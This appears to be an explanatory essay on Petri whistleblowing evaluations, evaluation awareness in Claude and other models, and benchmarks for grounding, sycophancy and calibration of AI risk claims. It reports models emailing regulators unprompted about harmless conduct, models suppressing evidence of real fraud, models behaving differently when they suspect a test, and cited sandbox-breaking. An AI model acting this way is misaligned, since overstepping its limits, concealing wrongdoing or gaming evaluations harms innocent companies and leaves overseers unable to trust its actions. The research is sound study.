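The researchers counted a run as whistleblowing only if the judge gave it a 9 or 10, which left out milder responses. In the original version, where the wrongdoing was real, the rate was about 80% for Opus 4.1, 75–78% for Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 25% for GPT-5, according to a chart from Anthropic. These models had powerful tools, wide access to files and freedom to act alone, so the rates don't show how often they would report anything in ordinary office work.

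Each of the other four versions removed one feature that the researchers thought might matter.

| Feature removed | What the model found instead | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to act | It was an assistant that reported to a human user | Lowest or nearly lowest rate for every model (under 5% for GPT-5) |
| Leadership's involvement | Senior managers seemed to have no part in the wrongdoing | Smaller fall, which varied between models |
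| The wrongdoing itself | The files described the conduct as harmless | Smaller fall, which varied between models |
| Hints of a cover-up | The same wrongdoing without remarks like "The FDA cannot find out about this" | Smallest fall, measurable only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 |

Some of this behaviour looks like good judgement, and a careful employee might do the same. Models in an assistant's role usually told the user what they had found and let the user decide what to do. Models preferred to raise the matter inside the organisation when senior managers seemed uninvolved, and contacted outside authorities only when senior managers were clearly implicated.

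Anthropic lists "how concerning the wrongdoing was" among the factors with a consistent effect, but it compared wrongdoing with harmless conduct. The results therefore don't show whether a model would report a fatal drug trial more readily than a padded expense claim.

### Clean water and sugar

In one harmless scenario, the company released clean water into the ocean. According to the files, this was safe, but they also contained messages about keeping it "under wraps" because the "optics might look bad". Another scenario involved putting sugar in candy. Models reported such conduct less often than real wrongdoing, but some still tried to report it.

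An accusation based on those files would be unsupported, because their only statement about harm is that there was none. In May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison tried a similar test, SnitchBench, with documents that did contain evidence of harm. They described a drug company that had recorded at least 102 serious adverse events, disclosed only 15 and concealed at least 12 deaths. OpenAI's o4-mini emailed its concerns to an address inside the company and contacted no one outside. Those documents would have supported a report to a regulator far better than the files in the clean water case.

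### Why a model might report clean water

Anthropic proposes that models treat an extreme scenario as a story and take the role of whistleblower because it makes narrative sense. Fiction writers are supposed to include only details that will matter later, a principle known as "Chekhov's gun", and a character who finds a hidden file usually exposes a scandal. Anthropic's main evidence for this explanation is that models reported harmless conduct as wrongdoing.

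The results from the version without hints of a cover-up count somewhat against this explanation. If such hints drive reporting, removing them should have reduced it in most models, but it had a measurable effect in only two of the seven. Real wrongdoing may have been enough to prompt a report without hints, and hints might matter more when the conduct is harmless. The study doesn't show whether this is so, because no version removed both the wrongdoing and the hints. The researchers also picked the four features after reading transcripts from Sonnet 3.7 alone, so it isn't surprising that one of them mattered for that model and not for most others.

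A model might also suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want. Petri's scenarios contained many clues. Some messages were dated 2024, but many of the tested models had learned from later text, so they could tell that the exchange wasn't live. The auditor's messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users' messages and asked 5.8 times as many questions. But the researchers mention models voicing such suspicions only occasionally, in whistleblowing scenarios set inside AI companies, where the files discussed safety tests. That is little evidence that models suspected a test in the clean water scenario, though they could have done so without saying it.

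The third possibility is that the model doesn't believe the files. A company has less reason to keep a discharge secret if the water really is clean. Suppose that 1% of companies that call a discharge clean are lying, and that liars are 20 times as likely to write "keep this under wraps". The message then raises the chance of a lie to about 17%. That would justify asking for a water test or telling a manager, but hardly accusing the company to outsiders. Distrust also explains the sugar case less well, because candy normally contains sugar, and nobody needs to be assured that it belongs there unless the label says "sugar-free".

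### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could keep the clean-water scenario and change one thing at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the rate of reporting.

| Change | Follows a story | Suspects a test | Distrusts the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent laboratory result, which the model can look up, confirms that the water is clean | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
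| Researchers suppress the model's internal signs of suspecting a test | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| The messages about secrecy are gone | Large fall | Uncertain | Large fall |

The most useful change is the one to the laboratory result. Removing the messages can't show whether the model reports because it is following a story or because of distrust, since secrecy is both a familiar plot device and a real reason for doubt. Suppressing the model's suspicion that it is being tested also has a weakness. If following a story means taking the scenario for fiction, this change might suppress that impression too, and reporting would then decrease under either explanation.

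It would also help to ask the model, in a separate run, how likely the water is to be harming anyone. A model that answers 1% and still writes to a regulator isn't acting on its own estimate of the harm.

Anthropic has already suppressed signs of test awareness in one model, though not to study whistleblowing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Opus 4.6 therefore seems to behave somewhat better when it shows signs of test awareness. Whether it would also report more or less often depends on whether it treats reporting or not reporting as the better behaviour.

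### More realistic tests and newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the harmless scenarios on 2026 models. Later versions of Petri offer some indirect evidence, because their developers have tried to make the scenarios harder to recognise as tests.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the old instructions and added a program that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, these changes cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Misaligned behaviour stayed broadly the same for most of the ten models in this comparison, but several showed less "unprompted initiative", meaning surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had asked for. Reporting a company to a regulator would often fit that description.

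This fall would be expected if models had been performing for the testers. But the rewritten scenarios also placed the incriminating material later and surrounded it with everyday content, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored it. Models that missed the material could not have reported it, whether or not they suspected a test. In the updated comparison, which used 181 instructions, OpenAI's GPT models showed the least unprompted initiative, consistent with GPT-5's low rate of whistleblowing.

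Making tests more realistic doesn't always change models' behaviour. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The "realism win rate", which measures how hard the transcripts are to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. This suggests that suspicion of being tested had little effect on the cheating, but the same may not be true of reporting wrongdoing. Petri 3.0, which Anthropic handed over to the non-profit Meridian Labs, has an add-on that also runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

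According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal states during its audits. A judge model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what the models did. Whistleblowing results need that estimate because a model that suspects a test might report more to look conscientious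 or less to look obedient.

Even the trend in awareness can depend on how it is measured. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that Opus 4.8 voiced more suspicion than other recent models in Anthropic's own tests, while Petri's data showed the opposite.

There are signs that newer models overstep less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given. An email to a regulator is hard to take back, so such a model would probably send fewer false reports. However, that description is the company's summary of a general audit, and a model that respects limits better could report less without being any better at recognising harmless conduct.

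### When a mistaken judgement becomes an action

A user who reads a false warning in a chat can ask a colleague about it or ignore it. When an agent sends the warning on its own, confidential files may reach outsiders and an innocent company may face an investigation before anyone has checked the claim. Anthropic therefore considers whistleblowing generally inappropriate for current models, which often have incomplete information and misinterpret it.

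False reports could far outnumber true ones even if an agent rarely reports harmless conduct. Suppose that one set of company files in 1,000 contains serious wrongdoing, and that an agent reports 80% of those cases and 5% of the harmless ones. It would send about 51 reports for every 1,000 sets of files, about 50 of them false. Real files seldom contain messages as suspicious as those in Petri's scenarios, so an agent could report far fewer than 5% of harmless sets.

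Training agents never to report would not by itself improve their judgement, because models can also conceal real wrongdoing, which is the opposite error from reporting clean water. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where the fraud and harm were real. Most chose to suppress the evidence to protect the company's profits, although some resisted and behaved appropriately.

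An attempt to report also doesn't show exactly what a model believed. People sometimes report a suspicion they think is probably wrong, because the harm would be serious if it were right. A count of reports could include both "please check this discharge" and "this company is poisoning the sea", which are very different claims.

All of this evidence concerns wrongdoing at a single organisation. To judge the clean water in the ocean scenario correctly, a model has to decide whether the conduct is harmful and whether anyone is to blame, but not how a failure would spread, how large it would be or how likely it is. A model could therefore handle that scenario well and still exaggerate the consequences of a payment outage, or the reverse.

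The same cues could mislead a model about an event on which a claim of systemic risk depends. An agent at the payment firm might find an email asking staff to keep the outage quiet until Monday. The firm might be hiding a danger to the banks, or it might just be embarrassed. If the agent took the email as proof of a cover-up, it could warn the regulator of a banking crisis, even though the email doesn't show how many banks rely on the firm.

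## How to test whether a risk claim is warranted

Suppose the payment firm's agent has drafted a warning to the regulator that the outage threatens the banking system. A manager reviewing the draft before it goes out can check it in four ways: compare each statement with its source, change the facts or the user's attitude and see how the agent's answer changes, estimate what the probability should be, or wait and see what happens. Researchers have done by far the most work on the first check, but it reveals little about whether a crisis is likely.

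### One claim at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in *FActScore*. They considered a single verdict on a whole answer too crude, because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 pieces of information each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

Researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Other freelancers removed irrelevant statements and checked the rest against Wikipedia.

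FActScore = facts that the source supports ÷ all facts checked

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Having people check the output cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also automated the checking with a language model that looks up Wikipedia passages. For each of the three systems, the best automated version came within two percentage points of the score from human checkers.

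The table applies the method to an invented warning about the outage.

| Statement in the warning | Source the agent cites | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm was offline for two days | Incident report | Yes |
| Nine of the region's 30 banks could not send payments | Incident report | Yes |
| An outage at a shared supplier can affect banks that don't use it | Study of a US cyberattack | Yes |
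| New technology is raising the risk of systemic cyber incidents | IMF report | Yes |
| The outage therefore threatens the banking system | None | No |

The warning scores 80%, even though its only unsupported statement is the one the regulator would act on. Min and colleagues' scoring method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. A claim of systemic risk can violate all three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because these roughly meet the assumptions, and they say the method doesn't suit debatable claims.

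### Scores on current benchmarks

Grounding benchmarks test whether a model's answers stay within its sources. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a document and a request, with instructions to use only that document. Two judge models check the answer, which fails if it makes even one unsupported claim or evades the request. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 62.1%. By March 2026, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%. The top score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version, but the judges have changed since then, so the lower recent scores don't mean that models got worse.

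*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. Models answer questions about law, research, medicine and coding over three turns and have to cite sources for their claims. Except in coding, a judge model looks up the sources, in full where necessary, and checks whether each one exists and supports the claim. In one case, a model cited a real benchmark paper but wrote that the benchmark covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

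Claude Opus 4.5 failed this check on 60.0% of claims without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning failed on 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. For coding, the researchers counted whole answers instead of individual claims. The rates are high partly because the questions are obscure and a true claim with a wrong reference counts as a failure.

Web search helped models find real sources much more than it helped them describe what the sources contain. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's overall error rate was slightly higher with web search.

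Results for long research reports vary with the benchmark. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims, depending on the system. On another, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

### How far to trust a judge model

Checking claims by hand is slow. In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims. The judge model agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% of decisions about content. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about content.

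Judges do worse when they have to assess a whole answer. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. The counts in this table are derived from the published rates. The last row is a hypothetical judge, included for comparison.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
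| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |
| Hypothetical judge that passes everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 79% |

A judge that labels every answer as grounded has the highest accuracy because most of the answers were grounded, but it can't identify the ungrounded ones. The researchers therefore chose their two judges by macro F1, which gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. Both judges scored only about 65 out of 100.

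Gemini flagged 75 answers as ungrounded, close to the 68 that people considered ungrounded, but 42 of its flags were mistakes. The totals were close because the answers it wrongly flagged nearly cancelled out the ones it missed. A benchmark average can therefore be roughly correct even if most of the judge's individual flags are wrong. These judges are poor at assessing individual answers, which is what a manager needs when deciding whether to trust a particular warning.

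Overstated conclusions are hard for people to judge too. In the study of research reports described earlier, Singha Roy and colleagues had two people score 73 claims for overstatement on a five-point scale. The two gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge model matched one of them 56% of the time. That person agreed on 62% of the claims that the judge model rated materially overstated. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that judge models and specialised detection programs still struggle to identify unsupported content.

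Judge models also tend to favour their own answers, so FACTS uses two judges from different companies. Even so, Gemini and GPT models, the same families as the judges, took the top four places for grounding in December 2025. Those models may have been better, and the judges don't favour everything their own companies make, since OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%. A judge from a third company would help show whether favouritism affected the ranking.

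Adding judges helps less with beliefs that all models share. If the tested model learned from its training text that payment outages often lead to banking crises, a judge trained on similar text may rate the claim as reasonable. Their agreement would then be weak evidence for the claim, as the 241 models' agreement on extinction is for theirs.

### A well-cited answer that is still wrong

The conclusion in the invented warning failed because it had no citation. If the agent now cited the IMF report for that conclusion, a lenient judge might pass it because the report discusses cyber risks to banks.

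Singha Roy and colleagues call one version of this error "unsupported composition", in which a model joins separately supported findings into a conclusion that no source has tested. For example, a report claimed that three techniques together would keep very large AI models fast. There was evidence that each technique could help in some settings, but none about using all three at once. The warning about the outage makes the same error by combining a regional outage, a mechanism seen in another country and a general trend.

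In the outage example, their search for contrary evidence could find the IMF's statement, in the same report the agent cited, that cyber incidents had not so far been systemic. But the search covers only documents the agent cited, so an agent that cited only alarming articles could still pass.

Models also cite documents they haven't opened. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from short search excerpts, which often leave out a study's qualifications. The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either step alone helped much less.

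*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has a judge decide separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether all the available evidence does. A good source found later doesn't make up for a bad citation, and a source that the checker failed to obtain doesn't count against the claim. This comes close to the distinction between grounded and warranted claims. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

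### Paired narratives

The manager can also test what drives the agent's answer by writing two versions of the incident report. In the weak version, a few regional banks depend on the firm. In the strong version, official records show that most of the country's banks depend on it and have no backup. She pairs each version with a neutral message and then with an alarmed one, and each time asks the agent for the probability of a banking crisis within a year. The numbers in this example are invented.

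| | Neutral user | Alarmed user |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 10% | 25% |
| Strong evidence | 30% | 45% |

The stronger evidence, which includes records about the whole banking system, raises the answer by 20 percentage points for both the calm and the alarmed user. The user's alarm raises it by 15 points, three quarters as much, whichever version of the report the agent reads. An alarmed user with weak evidence gets an answer of 25%, close to the 30% that a calm user gets with strong evidence.

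The manager could not have known from the 45% alone how much of it came from the records and how much from the tone of the message. The comparison measures those two effects, but it doesn't show whether the answers are accurate, because both effects would be the same size if every number in the table were 20 points higher.

As with the extinction estimates, chance can also produce such gaps. If repeated answers to the same version have a standard deviation of 8 points, two single answers could easily differ by 15 points. With 30 runs of each version, the margin of error on a comparison between two versions shrinks to about 4 points.

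Missing answers can also distort the result. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites Jackson and colleagues (2025), who found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. If the agent gives alarmed users a number only when that number is high, leaving out the replies without numbers will exaggerate the effect of alarm. The manager should report how often each version produced no number.

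In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni ran half of this experiment. They put 1,302 multiple-choice questions to 22 models twice, once neutrally and once with a confident but false statement from a supposed expert. GPT-5 adopted the false answer 4% of the time, GPT-4 80% and the small Qwen 2.5-1.5B 94%. GPT-5's rate was 14% on 100 hard questions without answer choices, so the 4% may understate how often it accepts false claims in ordinary conversation.

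Where possible, the researchers also recorded the probability that a model assigned to each option, which can show the effect of pressure even when the final answer stays the same. GPT-4's probability for the correct option fell by 0.51 on average. For a question with no settled answer, such as the chance of a banking crisis, a shift in probability is the only measurable effect.

*PARROT* varies only what the user says. No published study appears to have varied both the evidence for a claim of systemic risk and the user's stance on it.

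### When the user's alarm is evidence

A user's alarm can be evidence, as explained earlier, so some of the 15-point increase may be warranted. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9 and 25% is 1 to 3. By moving from 10% to 25%, the agent triples the odds, which treats alarm as three times as likely when a crisis is coming as when it isn't.

That would be far too much for a customer who knows only what is in the report. Her alarm is a reaction to facts the agent has already counted, so treating it as further evidence would count them twice. But suppose the user works on the firm's settlement desk and is alarmed because banks have started to withhold payments from one another. The report doesn't mention this, so her alarm carries new information and could justify a threefold increase or more. It would be better still if she said what she had seen, because the agent could then weigh that evidence directly.

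A fair test should vary the user's attitude separately from what she is in a position to know. One pair of messages should change only her attitude and keep her job and knowledge the same. Another pair should change what she is in a position to know and keep her tone calm. A good model's answers would change with her knowledge and hardly at all with her attitude.

*PARROT* combines the two. In its medical questions, the false claim comes from an experienced physician who claims to be confident. Outside a test, a physician's opinion on a medical question is good evidence, so it is sensible for a model to give it some weight. Çelebi and colleagues count a failure whenever the model adopts the physician's answer, which is correct for their questions because the physician is always wrong. Their failure rates therefore can't separate flattery from ordinary trust in experts.

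### Coherence and base rates

Some contradictions show up without outside evidence, as when Claude estimated less cyber risk from a more capable AI than from a less capable one. A model would make the same kind of mistake if it called a crisis within a month more likely than a crisis within a year.

An agent's probabilities can be coherent even if each is ten times too high, provided none exceeds 100%. To check whether they are too high or too low, the manager needs a base rate, which is how often comparable outages have led to a crisis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 of 100 did. She starts from 2% and adjusts for the new evidence with Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculation about ChatGPT's fifty confirmations. The rule multiplies the odds of a crisis by how many times more likely the evidence is if a crisis is coming than if it isn't.

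Suppose the records in the strong version are five times as likely to appear before a crisis as before an ordinary recovery. Finding them raises the odds of a crisis from 2:98 to 10:98, which is a probability of 10 ÷ 108, or about 9%.

The same calculation may be easier to follow with counts. Of 1,000 outages, 20 lead to a crisis and 980 don't. If such records exist in half of the 20 cases and a tenth of the 980, they exist in 10 cases that end in a crisis and 98 that don't. So only 10 of the 108 outages with such records, about 9%, lead to a crisis. The records are five times as common when a crisis follows, but the probability is still fairly low because only 2% of all outages lead to one.

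The agent told the neutral user 30%, but raising the probability from 2% to 30% would take evidence that is 21 times as likely before a crisis as otherwise, not five times. The agent's answer of 10% to the weak report is also too high. If that report is equally likely whether or not a crisis is coming, the probability should stay at 2%.

Most of the agent's error was present before it read the records. Its response to them was reasonable, since the evidence justified multiplying the odds by five and the agent multiplied them by 3.9. The paired narratives alone would have suggested that the agent overreacts to evidence, because its answer rose by 20 points where Bayes' rule gives a rise of 7. Telling it to give evidence less weight would be the wrong fix. It needs a better starting estimate, such as one based on the count of past outages.

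The 9% depends on the base rate of crises and on how much more likely the evidence is before a crisis than at other times. A count of 2 in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and the same calculation then gives between 1% and 27%. The agent's 30% is just above this range, and its 45% is far above it. But if the evidence were ten times as likely before a crisis, the central estimate would be 17%, and whoever chooses that factor usually has little data to go on.

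The choice of comparison group also matters. Crises will be very rare among all payment outages, but they may be more common among outages at firms on which most banks depend. The second group is a better comparison for the strong report. But its crisis rate already reflects the banks' dependence on the firm, so multiplying by five for that dependence would count it twice.

### Scoring forecasts against events

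All these calculations concern what the agent should have said at the time. A forecast can also be scored afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table shows the score that each answer about the outage would get on its own.

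| Stated probability | If no crisis follows | If a crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (Bayes' rule) | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 10% (weak evidence, neutral user) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 25% (weak evidence, alarmed user) | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 30% (strong evidence, neutral user) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 45% (strong evidence, alarmed user) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If a crisis follows, the highest answer, 45%, gets the best score. If none follows, it gets the worst. One outcome therefore can't show which answer was warranted. Over many forecasts, luck averages out. When an event has a true probability q and a forecaster always says p, the expected score is

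q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is unavoidable. The second is smallest when p equals q, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or playing down a risk.

Systemic crises are too rare for checking risk claims against outcomes to work well. If there is one national outage a year and each has a 2% chance of causing a crisis, there is a 55% chance that 30 years, and so 30 outages, will pass without a crisis. A model that always answered 0% would then have a perfect record.

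If the crisis comes with the 31st outage, the model that always forecast 0% gets a Brier score of 0.032, where lower is better. A model that always forecast 2% gets 0.031, and one that always forecast 10% gets 0.036, worse than the 0% model. The Brier score barely penalizes the 0% forecast, although it was by far the most harmful advice. The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalizes that forecast without limit because it depends on the probability given to what actually happened, but a single crisis would then decide the whole ranking.

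Researchers can score a model's predictions about smaller, more frequent events, such as whether the firm restores service by Friday or how many banks borrow from the central bank that week. These predictions test how well the model understands the early steps by which an outage could spread. If they are badly wrong, the model's claims about later steps deserve little trust. Accurate predictions are weaker evidence, because a model may understand ordinary outages and still misjudge the rare one that spreads.

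Some forecasts can't be counted separately. If a model makes 100 forecasts about 100 banks and one crisis hits all of them, that is closer to one test than to 100. A good warning will also look like a false alarm if a regulator acts on it and prevents the crisis.

An agent's stated confidence is not a substitute for a track record. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites Harsha and colleagues (2023), who found that models' stated confidence in their own explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

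### Missed alarms

So far the manager has mostly tested for exaggeration. If she tests only for that, an agent that never raises an alarm will score best.

Suppose she tests two agents on 100 incident reports, of which 10 describe a real danger to the banking system (invented numbers again). One agent dismisses all of them and is right 90% of the time. The other catches 8 of the 10 dangers but raises 9 false alarms, so it is right 89% of the time. The first agent is slightly more accurate, but if a missed danger does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, its mistakes do 100 units of harm and the second agent's do 29. She should report the share of dangers caught and the share of false alarms separately, as with the FACTS judges.

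Several of the tests described here reward caution. Min and colleagues point out that their score measures precision (how much of what a model writes is supported) but not recall (how much of what matters it includes), so a model can raise its score by saying less. An agent that reported only the length of the outage would get 100%, even if it left out that every bank in the country was affected. Singha Roy and colleagues define their error as drawing a conclusion too strong for the evidence, which excludes understating a danger. Because the expert in *PARROT* is always wrong, a model that ignored every user would get a perfect score.

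The FACTS suite offers a partial remedy by disqualifying evasive answers. Its test of factual recall also shows that the ranking of models can depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 55.7%, but GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 58.2%. Whether it is better to decline depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. When the question is whether a bank is about to fail, "I can't tell from this report" may be the best answer available, but only if someone then investigates further.

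### Events after training

A model can also miss a danger because its training data is out of date. Suppose the payment firm was a small regional business when the agent's training data ended, and six months later it took over payments for every bank in the country. Given a report of the outage, the agent relies on outdated information about the firm and classifies the event as minor. Its reasoning may be coherent and its base rate correct for small firms, but this firm is no longer small.

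No published benchmark appears to measure how often models dismiss real dangers for this reason, and existing tests largely avoid recent events. Fan and colleagues took their research questions from papers published up to 2023 so that the models would have seen them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues decided against basing their web search test on facts that appeared after training, because each model's training data end at a different time. They also removed questions whose answers were likely to change within five years. That makes the answers easy to mark, but it rules out facts that change, such as a firm's customers, backups and finances.

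In a side experiment with short questions, *HalluHard* found that models often guessed about obscure but real artworks and papers, and were more likely to decline to answer when the work was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because obscure works leave traces in the training data and invented ones do not. Real events that happened after training also leave no traces, so a model may respond to them as it does to invented works, which could lead it to doubt a true report. The researchers did not test this.

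The large improvements from web search in *HalluHard* suggest that it would help here too. But the research and medical questions in *HalluHard* came from papers and guidelines that had been public for years, while in the first days of an outage there may be only a few reports, some of them wrong. The agent may also not search if it is already confident about the firm. Even if it searches, it may rely on an excerpt that doesn't mention the takeover.

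A direct test would pair real events from after a model's training with invented ones of similar size, and present both to the model with and without web search. Without search, the model has little basis for telling them apart, and it should say so and ask for confirmation. With search, it should find notices from the regulator and the banks for a real bank outage, for example, and nothing for an invented one. A model that still dismisses both events or raises the alarm about both has not used what it found.
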